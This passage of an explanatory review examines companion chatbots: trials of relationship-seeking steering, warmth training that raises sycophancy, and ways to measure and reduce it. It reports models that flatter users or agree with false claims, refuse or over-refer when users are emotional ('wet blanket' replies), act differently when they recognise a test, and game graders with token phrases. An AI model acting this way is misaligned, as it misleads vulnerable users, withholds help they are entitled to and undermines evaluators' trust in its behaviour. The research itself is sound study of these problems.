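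The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in satisfaction with human contact after three weeks of agreeable advice, but it was half that size.

People who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. People with a stronger desire to connect with others tended to see it as more human, but lonelier people did not. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the desire to connect leads people to treat the chatbot as human, which then affects their relationships. That may be right, but they could not randomly assign people to see a chatbot as human, so the link might have another explanation. For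 example, people who readily notice social effects in general might also be quicker to see a chatbot as human.

### A trial that varied how much the AI sought a relationship

The largest of these trials is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations. They wanted to change how strongly a chatbot tried to form a bond with users while leaving its other abilities much the same.

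A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Kirk and colleagues changed those numbers directly:

1. They used language models to write thousands of example conversations with two kinds of reply. One kind sought a relationship, for instance by expressing feelings, claiming human experiences or showing an interest in the user. The other was cool and formal.
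2. They trained a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it to the model's own numbers at one layer. Subtracting it made the second kind more likely.
3. They multiplied the vector by a dose, λ, to control the strength of the effect:

new internal numbers = original internal numbers + λ × steering vector

The researchers steered the open model Llama-3.1-70B at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves its behavior unchanged. Users can often talk a model out of a developer's written instruction to be friendly. When simulated users asked for a change of style, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

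In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier chats. About nine in ten of those who started were still taking part at the end.

The table compares people who had relationship-seeking models (doses above 0) with those who had relationship-avoiding ones (doses below 0), on scales from 0 to 100:

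| What people reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI is likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected to and understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
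| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People liked the relationship-seeking AI more and became more attached to it, but found it no more helpful. Attachment peaked at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.3, which is already fairly close to the dose that produced the most attachment.

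### Liking it less and missing it more

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. It narrowed because people came to find the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding models more so. A developer that collects ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later.

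By contrast, sadness about the end of the week's conversations rose by almost 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking models. People felt less understood as the weeks passed.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants showed a combination of falling enjoyment and rising sadness. They compare this to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something after they have stopped liking it much. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Discussing emotional subjects is closer to how people use a real companion. Among people who did so with a relationship-seeking model, there was one more case for every 11 people than among those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding model.

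Kirk and colleagues call this pattern "dependency", which seems too strong. They counted anyone whose enjoyment fell and sadness rose, even slightly. They measured sadness with a single question, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Some may simply have been sorry that a pleasant routine was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

Participants' behaviour gives some further evidence of attachment. At the end of the study, they could finish at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. The 44% who said goodbye reported much more sadness than those who didn't. But people who used relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye on average, partly because many who used the coldest version also did so.

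### Health after a month

The relationship-seeking models improved people's mood briefly but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. Unlike the trial with word games, this one was large enough to rule out fairly small average differences. Including the margin of error, the estimated effect ranged from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.02 to +0.10 for social health.

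People talked to even the coldest version every weekday, so we can't tell from these figures whether a companion is better than none. To find out, Kirk and colleagues used a second trial, in which 1,506 people had one session with the AI and answered questions again about a month later. People who had discussed emotional subjects for four weeks had about the same emotional health as the one-session group, and those who had discussed politics had slightly better emotional health.

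This comparison wasn't random, because each trial recruited its own participants, and it would be surprising if arguing about government policy were good for people. But within the main trial, where assignment was random, people who talked about their problems also finished 0.06 standard deviations below those who talked about politics. The difference is too small to be alarming, but it is a poor result for conversations meant to provide support.

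The trial also raises a question about honesty, because the relationship-seeking models simulated emotion and claimed experiences they had never had. After a month with one of these models, people's belief that AI is really conscious was about 5 points higher on the 100-point scale, though most still didn't believe it. A single session had no such effect. It seems that people who hear such claims every day may start to apply them to AI in general.

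The relationship-seeking models were also more sycophantic. In tests across a slightly wider range of doses, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. People may have become attached to the warmth, the agreement or both, and the trial can't separate them. (The next section looks at whether training can.)

### Why the results differ

The favourable and unfavourable results don't necessarily conflict. In the favourable ones, people felt less lonely, or in a better mood, right after a chat, but someone can feel better every evening and still be just as lonely at the end of the month. A few minutes of relief aren't evidence of lasting improvement, though they still matter to a person in distress.

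The effect of a companion chatbot also depends heavily on what people would have done instead. In one experiment, the alternative was sitting alone without a phone for 15 minutes. That is a fair comparison for someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to call, but a poor one for a student who would otherwise have seen a friend. A companion could help the first person and harm the second.

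The participants also differed in whether they had sought a companion. The students using Replika had chosen one and kept using it. Most of the British adults had never used AI for companionship or emotional support, and only 4% did so daily. Many were therefore trying something they hadn't been looking for. People who want a companion might benefit more from one, but they might also find it harder to stop using it.

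Frequent users describe benefits that a loneliness score can miss. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly, and collected their diaries and chats. All 24 mentioned convenience. "It's there whenever I'm in trouble," one wrote. Many also worried less about privacy or embarrassment than they would have with a person. But Volpato and colleagues thought that the chatbots' constantly positive, personal language made it harder to remember that they were machines. One of the Replika students worried about feeling dependent on the app for their mental health.

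An average can also hide serious effects on a few people. Suppose a chatbot lowers the emotional health of one user in 20 by half a standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.025 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of error of even the largest trial. A benefit of that size to one user in 20 would be just as hard to detect. The trial's result may therefore be accurate for the typical British adult but provide little evidence about a suicidal student whom Replika helped, or about the teenagers in the lawsuits, who were too young to take part.

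Researchers can't ethically give isolated teenagers a companion chatbot they expect to be harmful. But they could recruit adults who already use one heavily, help a random half cut down, and follow both groups for a year. This would test whether heavy use causes the loneliness associated with it. The researchers would have to reduce use gradually and offer other support, because some Replika users were badly hurt when their companions changed overnight.

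## Training chatbots to be warm without false agreement

The relationship-seeking models in the British trial were warmer and more sycophantic than the others. A developer who wants only the warmth needs to know whether a model can have it without the sycophancy.

In principle, a chatbot can be warm without agreeing falsely. A kind doctor can still tell a patient that a lump needs a biopsy, and in the experiments on quarrels, a friendly reply that told people they were wrong influenced them about as much as a machine-like one. But people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings, and language models learn from what people write. A model that learns to sound kind may therefore also learn to agree, even if its developer wanted only the kindness.

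### Five models trained to sound kinder

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested warmth training on five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer. Its instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every factual detail while adding "caring, personal language", reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

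Finally, they put the same questions to the original and the warm version of each model. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | +8.6 |
| Questions that invite a common falsehood | +8.4 |
| Requests about conspiracy theories | +5.4 |
| Trivia | +4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test, so this was a large change. (In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.)

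Warm models' mistakes could be dangerous. Most models will answer that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack. But the Oxford Internet Institute's research summary *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) quotes a warm model's answer that began, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a mistaken belief about the answer. This changed how much worse the warm models did than the originals:

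| What the user added | Extra wrong answers from the warm model (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from separate analyses, so small differences between them mean little. But users' sadness clearly made the results worse, which is a problem for companion chatbots because people often turn to them when they are sad. In one example, a user who feels low says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

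The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The models had therefore not simply become less capable. Their replies were a little shorter, but this explained very little of the rise in errors.

### Was the warmth to blame?

Any further training can damage a model, whatever the tone of the examples. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This suggests the warmth caused the damage, not the extra training.

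Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They ran a comparison that the first experiment lacked, training models on the original ChatGPT replies with no change of tone. These models often got worse by about as much as the warm ones. A small Llama model, for example, lost 9 points on truthfulness with either set of replies. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, which are mostly single questions with short answers.

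Each explanation may be right for some models. Shi and colleagues retrained only models with about 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the three models in the cold comparison were much larger. Small models may forget more when they learn something new, which would fit the smallest model's drop in score on the knowledge test in the first experiment. The most useful next test would be the no-change comparison on the larger models, which nobody has yet reported.

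The reply is also weak evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. Its three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any retraining, so there was little room for an increase.

In fact, one of the results in the reply supports the original worry. Shi and colleagues built a second set of training examples that resembled the tests more closely, which should have reduced the mismatch. One version was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm for users with mistaken views and warm for emotional support. A test of honesty then checked whether the models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure:

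| Model | Honest before retraining | After warm replies throughout | After tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Constant warmth made all three models less honest, and each did better when its tone matched the task. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but the direction of the results was the same for all three models.

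The two teams also found different effects of emotional remarks. When Shi and colleagues added such remarks to their questions, the models became slightly less sycophantic rather than more. Their models had to choose from fixed answers, while those in the first experiment wrote freely and so had more room to comfort the user.

Whether warmth conflicts with honesty seems to depend on what a model has learned. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small and medium-sized open models that played characters with more or less agreeable personalities. Agreeable characters were much more sycophantic in some models, but in others the link was weak, absent or reversed. If the conflict were inherent, we would expect the same pattern in every model. Ibrahim and colleagues are similarly cautious, concluding that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default".

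The researchers also didn't look for conversations in which a user was wrong and the chatbot kindly said so, though a good companion would need to do this. A model trained on their broad mix of conversations sees many examples of reassurance and perhaps very few of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding such examples, including replies from skilled therapists, but we don't yet know whether this would work.

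### Examples that teach a model to disagree

An early remedy came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They found that models would agree with false sums if the user did, even though the models could tell that the sums were wrong when nobody offered an opinion. More knowledge would not have fixed this. The models needed to learn that a user's opinion doesn't change the answer, and the researchers taught them with artificial examples:

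1. Take a question with a known answer, such as whether a film review is positive or negative.
2. Add an invented user who gives an opinion about the answer, which may be right or wrong.
3. Train the model to give the correct answer in either case.

The invented users have to be right some of the time. If they were always wrong, the model could learn to contradict everybody.

This reduced sycophancy on the false sums and on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. But the training examples all had known answers. Companion chatbots probably need examples about people's lives, which are harder to write. Anthropic tried this in 2026 after studying how people sought guidance from its chatbot, Claude. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations and in 25% of the ones about relationships. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*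 reports a rate of 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic attributed this partly to Claude "hearing only one side of a story".

Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the situations in which Claude had most often given in, and trained its next models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and also improved on other subjects. This is the most encouraging result so far for companion chatbots, because the training conversations dealt with the kind of problem that people bring to such chatbots. But the two versions of Claude differ in many ways, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the new conversations.

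### Penalizing agreement

A developer can also change the reward that the model learns from:

reward = quality score − c × (1 if the reply agrees when it shouldn't, otherwise 0)

Here c is the size of the penalty. In the invented example used earlier for GPT-4o, users' ratings had a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scored 0.95 and the candid one 0.90, and training raised flattery from 20% of replies to 40%. A penalty of 0.05 would cancel the flattering reply's lead and leave flattery at 20%. A penalty of 0.10 would cut it to about 8%, and a penalty of 0.25 would cut it to 0.5%.

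It is hard to tell when a reply shouldn't have agreed. Most developers would leave that decision to another language model, which will make mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful automatic judge of this kind, built at Meta, that matched the majority view of three human labellers 92% of the time. Suppose a judge is right 92% of the time about every kind of reply, and 10 in 100 agreeing replies are sycophantic. It would correctly penalize about 9 of those 10, but also about 7 of the 90 replies that were right to agree. More than two in five penalties would therefore teach the model to object to someone who was right.

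The judge's instructions can also encourage false agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and marked down those that "challenge the user's position". The rules for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A company that wants a supportive companion could easily write similar rules by accident.

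They then trained a small model with these rules and with opposite ones that played down each value. After 1,000 steps, they measured how often it agreed when it shouldn't:

| Rules used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasized the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Played down the value | 36.9% |

The model trained to be supportive wrongly agreed about 6 points more often than the one trained against supportiveness, the largest gap for any value. The average gap was only 3 points, though it was still growing when training stopped. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random instead, some models trained toward a value wrongly agreed less often than those trained against it.

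Playing down these values reduced false agreement by only one point compared with neutral rules. That is a small benefit for making a companion less supportive, and it suggests that a penalty has to target false agreement directly.

Developers can also choose their raters more carefully. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings. In one, raters clearly favoured the more agreeable reply to mistaken moral claims. In another, which drew on people from five countries to capture a range of values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

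### Adjusting a model from the inside

Training changes a model's habits only indirectly. Persona vectors work on its internal activity, much like the steering vector in the British trial. To make one, researchers describe a trait in words. For sycophancy, *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses a model that pleases users "by emphasizing praise and agreement". They then collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and compare the model's internal numbers:

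persona vector = average numbers for sycophantic replies − average numbers for other replies

Developers can monitor sycophancy during a conversation by measuring how far the model's activity points in this vector's direction. They can also subtract the vector at a chosen strength, as in the British trial, to make the model less sycophantic.

According to *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that such vectors can control sycophancy. The 2026 paper tested whether vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, could do the same without any examples of sycophancy. In the Gemma model, vectors for selected critical roles worked 68% as well as a vector made specifically for sycophancy. In Qwen, they worked 98% as well. The skeptic and judge vectors also caused no errors on 16 factual questions.

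Sixteen questions are far too few to show that the method is safe, and the researchers did not test whether it damages the model's other abilities. They also had to tune the strength for each task.

Subtracting the vector from a companion chatbot also risks removing praise that a user has earned, because the description of the trait mentions praise as well as agreement. In the British trial, the vector that made models seek a relationship also made them more sycophantic, so the two traits seem to overlap inside the model. Researchers would need to show that they can remove false agreement while people still find the chatbot kind.

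### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

All these methods need a clear idea of the behaviour a company wants. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). OpenAI does so in the Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on flattery. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be sycophantic, and it considers it dishonest to placate people with deliberately vague answers. Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that it is fine "to say something that's hard to hear" as long as it isn't harsh, because doing so shows care for the person. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI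 placed both at the "user level", so users can change these defaults through their instructions.

Anthropic tells Claude not to encourage engagement or dependence that isn't in the person's genuine interest. In late 2025, OpenAI added guidance that its models should support people's ties to the wider world, even when someone treats the chatbot as a companion.

Both documents make an exception for role-play, since a model that plays a part at the user's request isn't lying. Anthropic also forbids Claude to deny being an AI when someone sincerely asks. This rule is a sensible response to the problem Character.AI's users met, but the model still has to work out whether the question is sincere.

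A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the flattering update of April 2025. In March 2026 the company published a set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a way to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but admits in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude "might not always adhere" to it. Anthropic also has some models for specialized uses that the constitution doesn't fully fit. Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution applies to a company that trains its own companion chatbot.

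### What the companies' tests can show

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, released in mid-2026, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Later cards show less clear progress in how its models treat vulnerable users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports mental health results similar to those of Opus 5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, Anthropic reports mixed results on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved that model's handling of harmful requests in Anthropic's own app, but another company building a companion on the model might not include them.

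These tests are much shorter than real companionship. Some use a single message, and others a conversation of several turns. The 19 people whose delusional spirals Moore and colleagues studied had logs averaging more than 20,000 messages each. A model may hold its position for ten messages and abandon it after a thousand. Claude is sycophantic more often when users push back, which suggests that persistence makes it more likely to give in.

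Models can also recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behaviour tests, an automated judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour, so we don't know whether it made the model more candid, less candid or different in some other way. If it made the model more candid, the tests will overstate its candour with real users.

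Anthropic's figures of 9% and 25% are more useful here because they come from real conversations. However, they cover a general assistant, and most of the people asking it for guidance were probably not treating it as a partner. To learn about companions, a company would have to test characters that users had been talking to for months.

### When the chatbot remembers the user

Memory makes a companion chatbot feel like a friend, but can also make it more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for whatever they liked over two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, with or without a student's chat history, and measured a form of social sycophancy, which was how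 often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing.

A short memory profile summarizing what the chatbot had learned about the student had the largest effect in three of the models, raising sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic when it had the full conversations, but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either.

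Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more sycophantic after artificial conversations unrelated to any of the students. So in some models, a long conversation may be enough to encourage agreement, whoever the user is.

The researchers also found that the model's political explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred them. So a model that can infer more about its user may also be better at telling them what they want to hear.

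Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with profiles of invented users and found a smaller effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to details about the person asking.

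The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. A companion with a good memory may do the opposite and retrieve what it knows about a user just before it replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for correction or disagreement. That would help with a question about tax law, but it is harder to do for a question about the user's marriage, where advice is often useful because it draws on the history. A companion that remembers last month's quarrel could use it to take the user's side again, or to point out that the same thing has now happened three times.

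### Models that object too much

A company can lower a model's sycophancy score by training it to object more often, even without good reason. This may have happened with Sonnet 5. According to its system card, sycophancy fell, but Anthropic found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for those that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

This fault could do real harm in a companion chatbot. Suppose a woman writes that her father died last week and that she should have visited him more. A sycophantic chatbot tells her, without any basis for saying so, that nobody could have done more. An overcorrected one assesses her message as a claim and reminds her that she chose to work most weekends. A better chatbot tells her that many people feel this kind of regret after a death, and asks what her visits were like. This reply says nothing false and doesn't judge her conduct before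 she wants that.

Models can also fail people by being too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services without answering. In another test, they told models to be warm about emotional matters, be direct about factual ones, and avoid unnecessary warmth. The models applied the last instruction too broadly and gave less empathetic answers to people seeking counselling.

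Many measures of sycophancy would miss these faults. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built can detect inappropriate pushback, meaning a strong challenge to a true claim. But their main measure counts only inappropriate agreement, so a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. Companies should report both kinds of mistake, and test for them using messages from people who need comfort as well as from people who are wrong.

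A chatbot could also ask what the user wants. Replika's founder proposed letting people choose between comfort and a challenge before a conversation, which would probably prevent many unwanted lectures. But a person who asks only for comfort may also mention that they have stopped taking their medication, and a caring response has to address that.

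## Can user wellbeing be made a training objective?

A penalty for false agreement only teaches a model what to avoid. Companion companies say they want their users' lives to go well, and in principle they could train for that directly by rewarding replies that leave people better off. But training requires a score for every reply, so someone has to decide what "better off" means and how to measure it.

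### Four things a company could reward

| Target | Who judges it, and when | How a model could score well without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | The user, seconds after the reply | Flatter the user |
| Approval on reflection | The same user, weeks later, after seeing how things turned out | Persuade the user that the advice was good, or change what the user wants |
| Clinical or social outcomes | A clinician or a questionnaire, after weeks or months | Drive away the users who are doing worst, or coach the others on their answers |
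| Preserved independence | A trained rater who reads the conversations, or a test of how users manage without the chatbot | Add "but it's your decision" to the same advice, or refuse to advise at all |

Approval on reflection seems like a good compromise because users still judge the replies, but only after seeing the consequences. For example, the man who hid the loss of his job would rate the comforting reply after his savings had run out.

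People don't always find out that advice was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for conversations in which users had apparently acted on what Claude told them. Users gave fewer thumbs-up than usual when they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it, but more than usual when they had come to believe something false. Most of those with false beliefs showed no sign of doubt. So reflection can correct advice that visibly backfires, but it may reward a chatbot for encouraging a false belief.

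In another part of the study, a model graded replies on whether they encouraged users to hand over their decisions. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot trained on those grades could learn to add such phrases without changing its advice.

### How much weight is enough?

Suppose a company combines immediate approval with later benefit:

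total = (1 − w) × approval + w × benefit

Here w is the weight on benefit, from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented:

| Reply | Approval | Later benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and false | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5w |
| Validating and candid | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.1w |

The candid reply scores higher when 0.6 + 0.1w > 0.8 − 0.5w, which is true when w is more than one third. At w = 0.5, for example, it scores 0.65 and the other reply scores 0.55. The company can still care more about approval than about benefit, as long as it gives benefit more than a third of the weight it gives approval.

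This depends on measuring later benefit. If the company's "benefit" score is a rating that users give the same day, it may only measure approval again. In that case, the false reply gets 0.8 on both measures and the candid one gets 0.6 on both, so the false reply scores higher at every weight, including w = 1.

Most real measures would fall somewhere in between. If a share q of the benefit score reflects real later benefit and the rest copies approval, the candid reply wins only when

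w × q > 1/3.

If half of the wellbeing score reflects real benefit, the company has to give the score more than two thirds of the weight in training to avoid producing a chatbot that flatters users. If less than a third of it does, no weight is enough. A company could therefore truthfully say that it puts 90% of the weight on "wellbeing" and still train a flattering chatbot.

### Why later benefit is hard to measure

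The first obstacle is that a user's marriage or depression may take months to improve, and by then the company may have replaced the model that gave the advice.

Many things besides a single reply can affect a user's wellbeing over a month. Someone who sends a companion 100 messages a day gets about 3,000 replies in that time, and may also change jobs or start taking medication. Suppose one kind of reply improves people's wellbeing a month later by 0.02 standard deviations, which would be a lot for a single message. A company would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and it would learn about only that kind of reply.

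Comparing two whole versions of a companion is much easier. If one version improved later wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations more than the other, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A company can therefore realistically use later wellbeing to choose between versions, but not to score each reply. To train on it, the company would need a second model that uses the conversation to predict later benefit, and that model could be wrong in the same ways as any other reward model.

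Departures are also hard to interpret, because a user who stops opening the app may have made friends, lost patience with it or gone into hospital. Chai's engagement labels marked the end of every conversation as a failure, but counting every departure as a success would be just as wrong. The company could ask people why they left, but those in the worst state are probably the least likely to answer.

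To do better, a company would have to collect intimate information, including about users' lives outside the app. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a November 2026 paper on companion chats, Nguyen, Li and colleagues warn that safety monitoring could itself become surveillance, particularly if a company keeps the results as user profiles or uses them to increase engagement. A company could use a list of its loneliest users to protect them, but it could also use the list to find people who might pay for a virtual girlfriend. If the company were sold, the list could pass to the new owner.

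### What the benchmarks score

Data on how users fare later is hard to get, so researchers mostly score a chatbot's replies for features they expect to be good or bad for people.

ELEPHANT, the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues built in 2025 to measure social sycophancy, is one example. GPT-4o reads each reply and decides whether it shows a given behaviour. For requests for personal advice, the averages across eight models were far above those for human advisers:

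| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges, or suggests instead of telling | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests ways to cope but not to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

A fifth measure counts how often a model clears someone whom Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel, which happened 42% of the time.

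To check GPT-4o's labels, three people labelled 150 replies for each behaviour. GPT-4o matched their majority label at least 83% of the time on every measure. But the three were students and researchers who knew the project, and they had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round. The result suggests that GPT-4o can apply the researchers' definitions, but therapists or users might label the same replies differently.

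A later version of the quarrel test avoids some of this dependence on human verdicts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes using 1,000 pairs of posts, each pair presenting one conflict from both sides. If a model clears whichever party is asking, its verdict depends on who is asking and not on the facts of the quarrel.

INTIMA is closer to companionship. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, began with 53 Reddit posts about emotional ties to chatbots and had language models write 368 messages like those such users might send. One tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands the user. Another model, Qwen-3, then rates each reply for four behaviours that reinforce companionship:

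- agreeing too much
- claiming human qualities
- keeping the user talking
- presenting the chatbot as better than people

It also rates four that maintain boundaries, such as pointing the user to other people or declining to act human.

All four models tested reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist when users treated it as a friend or lover. But when users mentioned loneliness, grief or mental illness, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable.

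That may be a fault, but INTIMA can't show that it is. One user says that talking to the chatbot has been a lifesaver during a period of anxiety and depression. Claude answers, "It's completely okay to not be okay right now", while Phi-4 suggests a mental health professional. Which reply is better might depend on whether the person already has a therapist. The label for keeping users talking also covers follow-up questions, which good listeners often ask. If a company trained a model to set boundaries as often as possible, lonely people might get a referral every time they said something personal.

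Kaffee and colleagues' description of their method gives no figure for how well Qwen-3 agrees with human raters. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaced the single judge with a panel of three models, which gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. Using a panel makes the scores more stable, but all three models can be wrong in the same way about what a lonely person needs.

HumaneBench, from Building Humane Technology, is meant to assess wellbeing more broadly. Built In describes the developer as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, the benchmark covers 800 situations, such as a teenager's worries about body image, and scores models on respect for the user's attention, empowerment, honesty, safety and longer-term wellbeing.

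Most usefully, it also tests models after telling them to disregard those principles. ForkLog reports that 67% of the 15 models then began to behave harmfully, and that only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. The test is realistic because any company that builds a companion on someone else's model writes its own instructions, and may care more about engagement than about users' wellbeing. All of those models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the method.

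Like most of these tests, HumaneBench scores one reply at a time. Its developer acknowledges this in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, and points out that testing whether a chatbot fosters dependence requires following it over the course of a relationship. The trustworthiness of any such score also depends on the judge. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?* presents MIT's ImpactBench as an independent platform. ImpactBench publishes the transcripts behind its scores, so outsiders can at least read the conversations that were judged.

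### Classifiers that read real conversations

Other researchers have applied similar labels to what people write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's definition is fairly strict, since it counts only attachment that comes at the expense of users' relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

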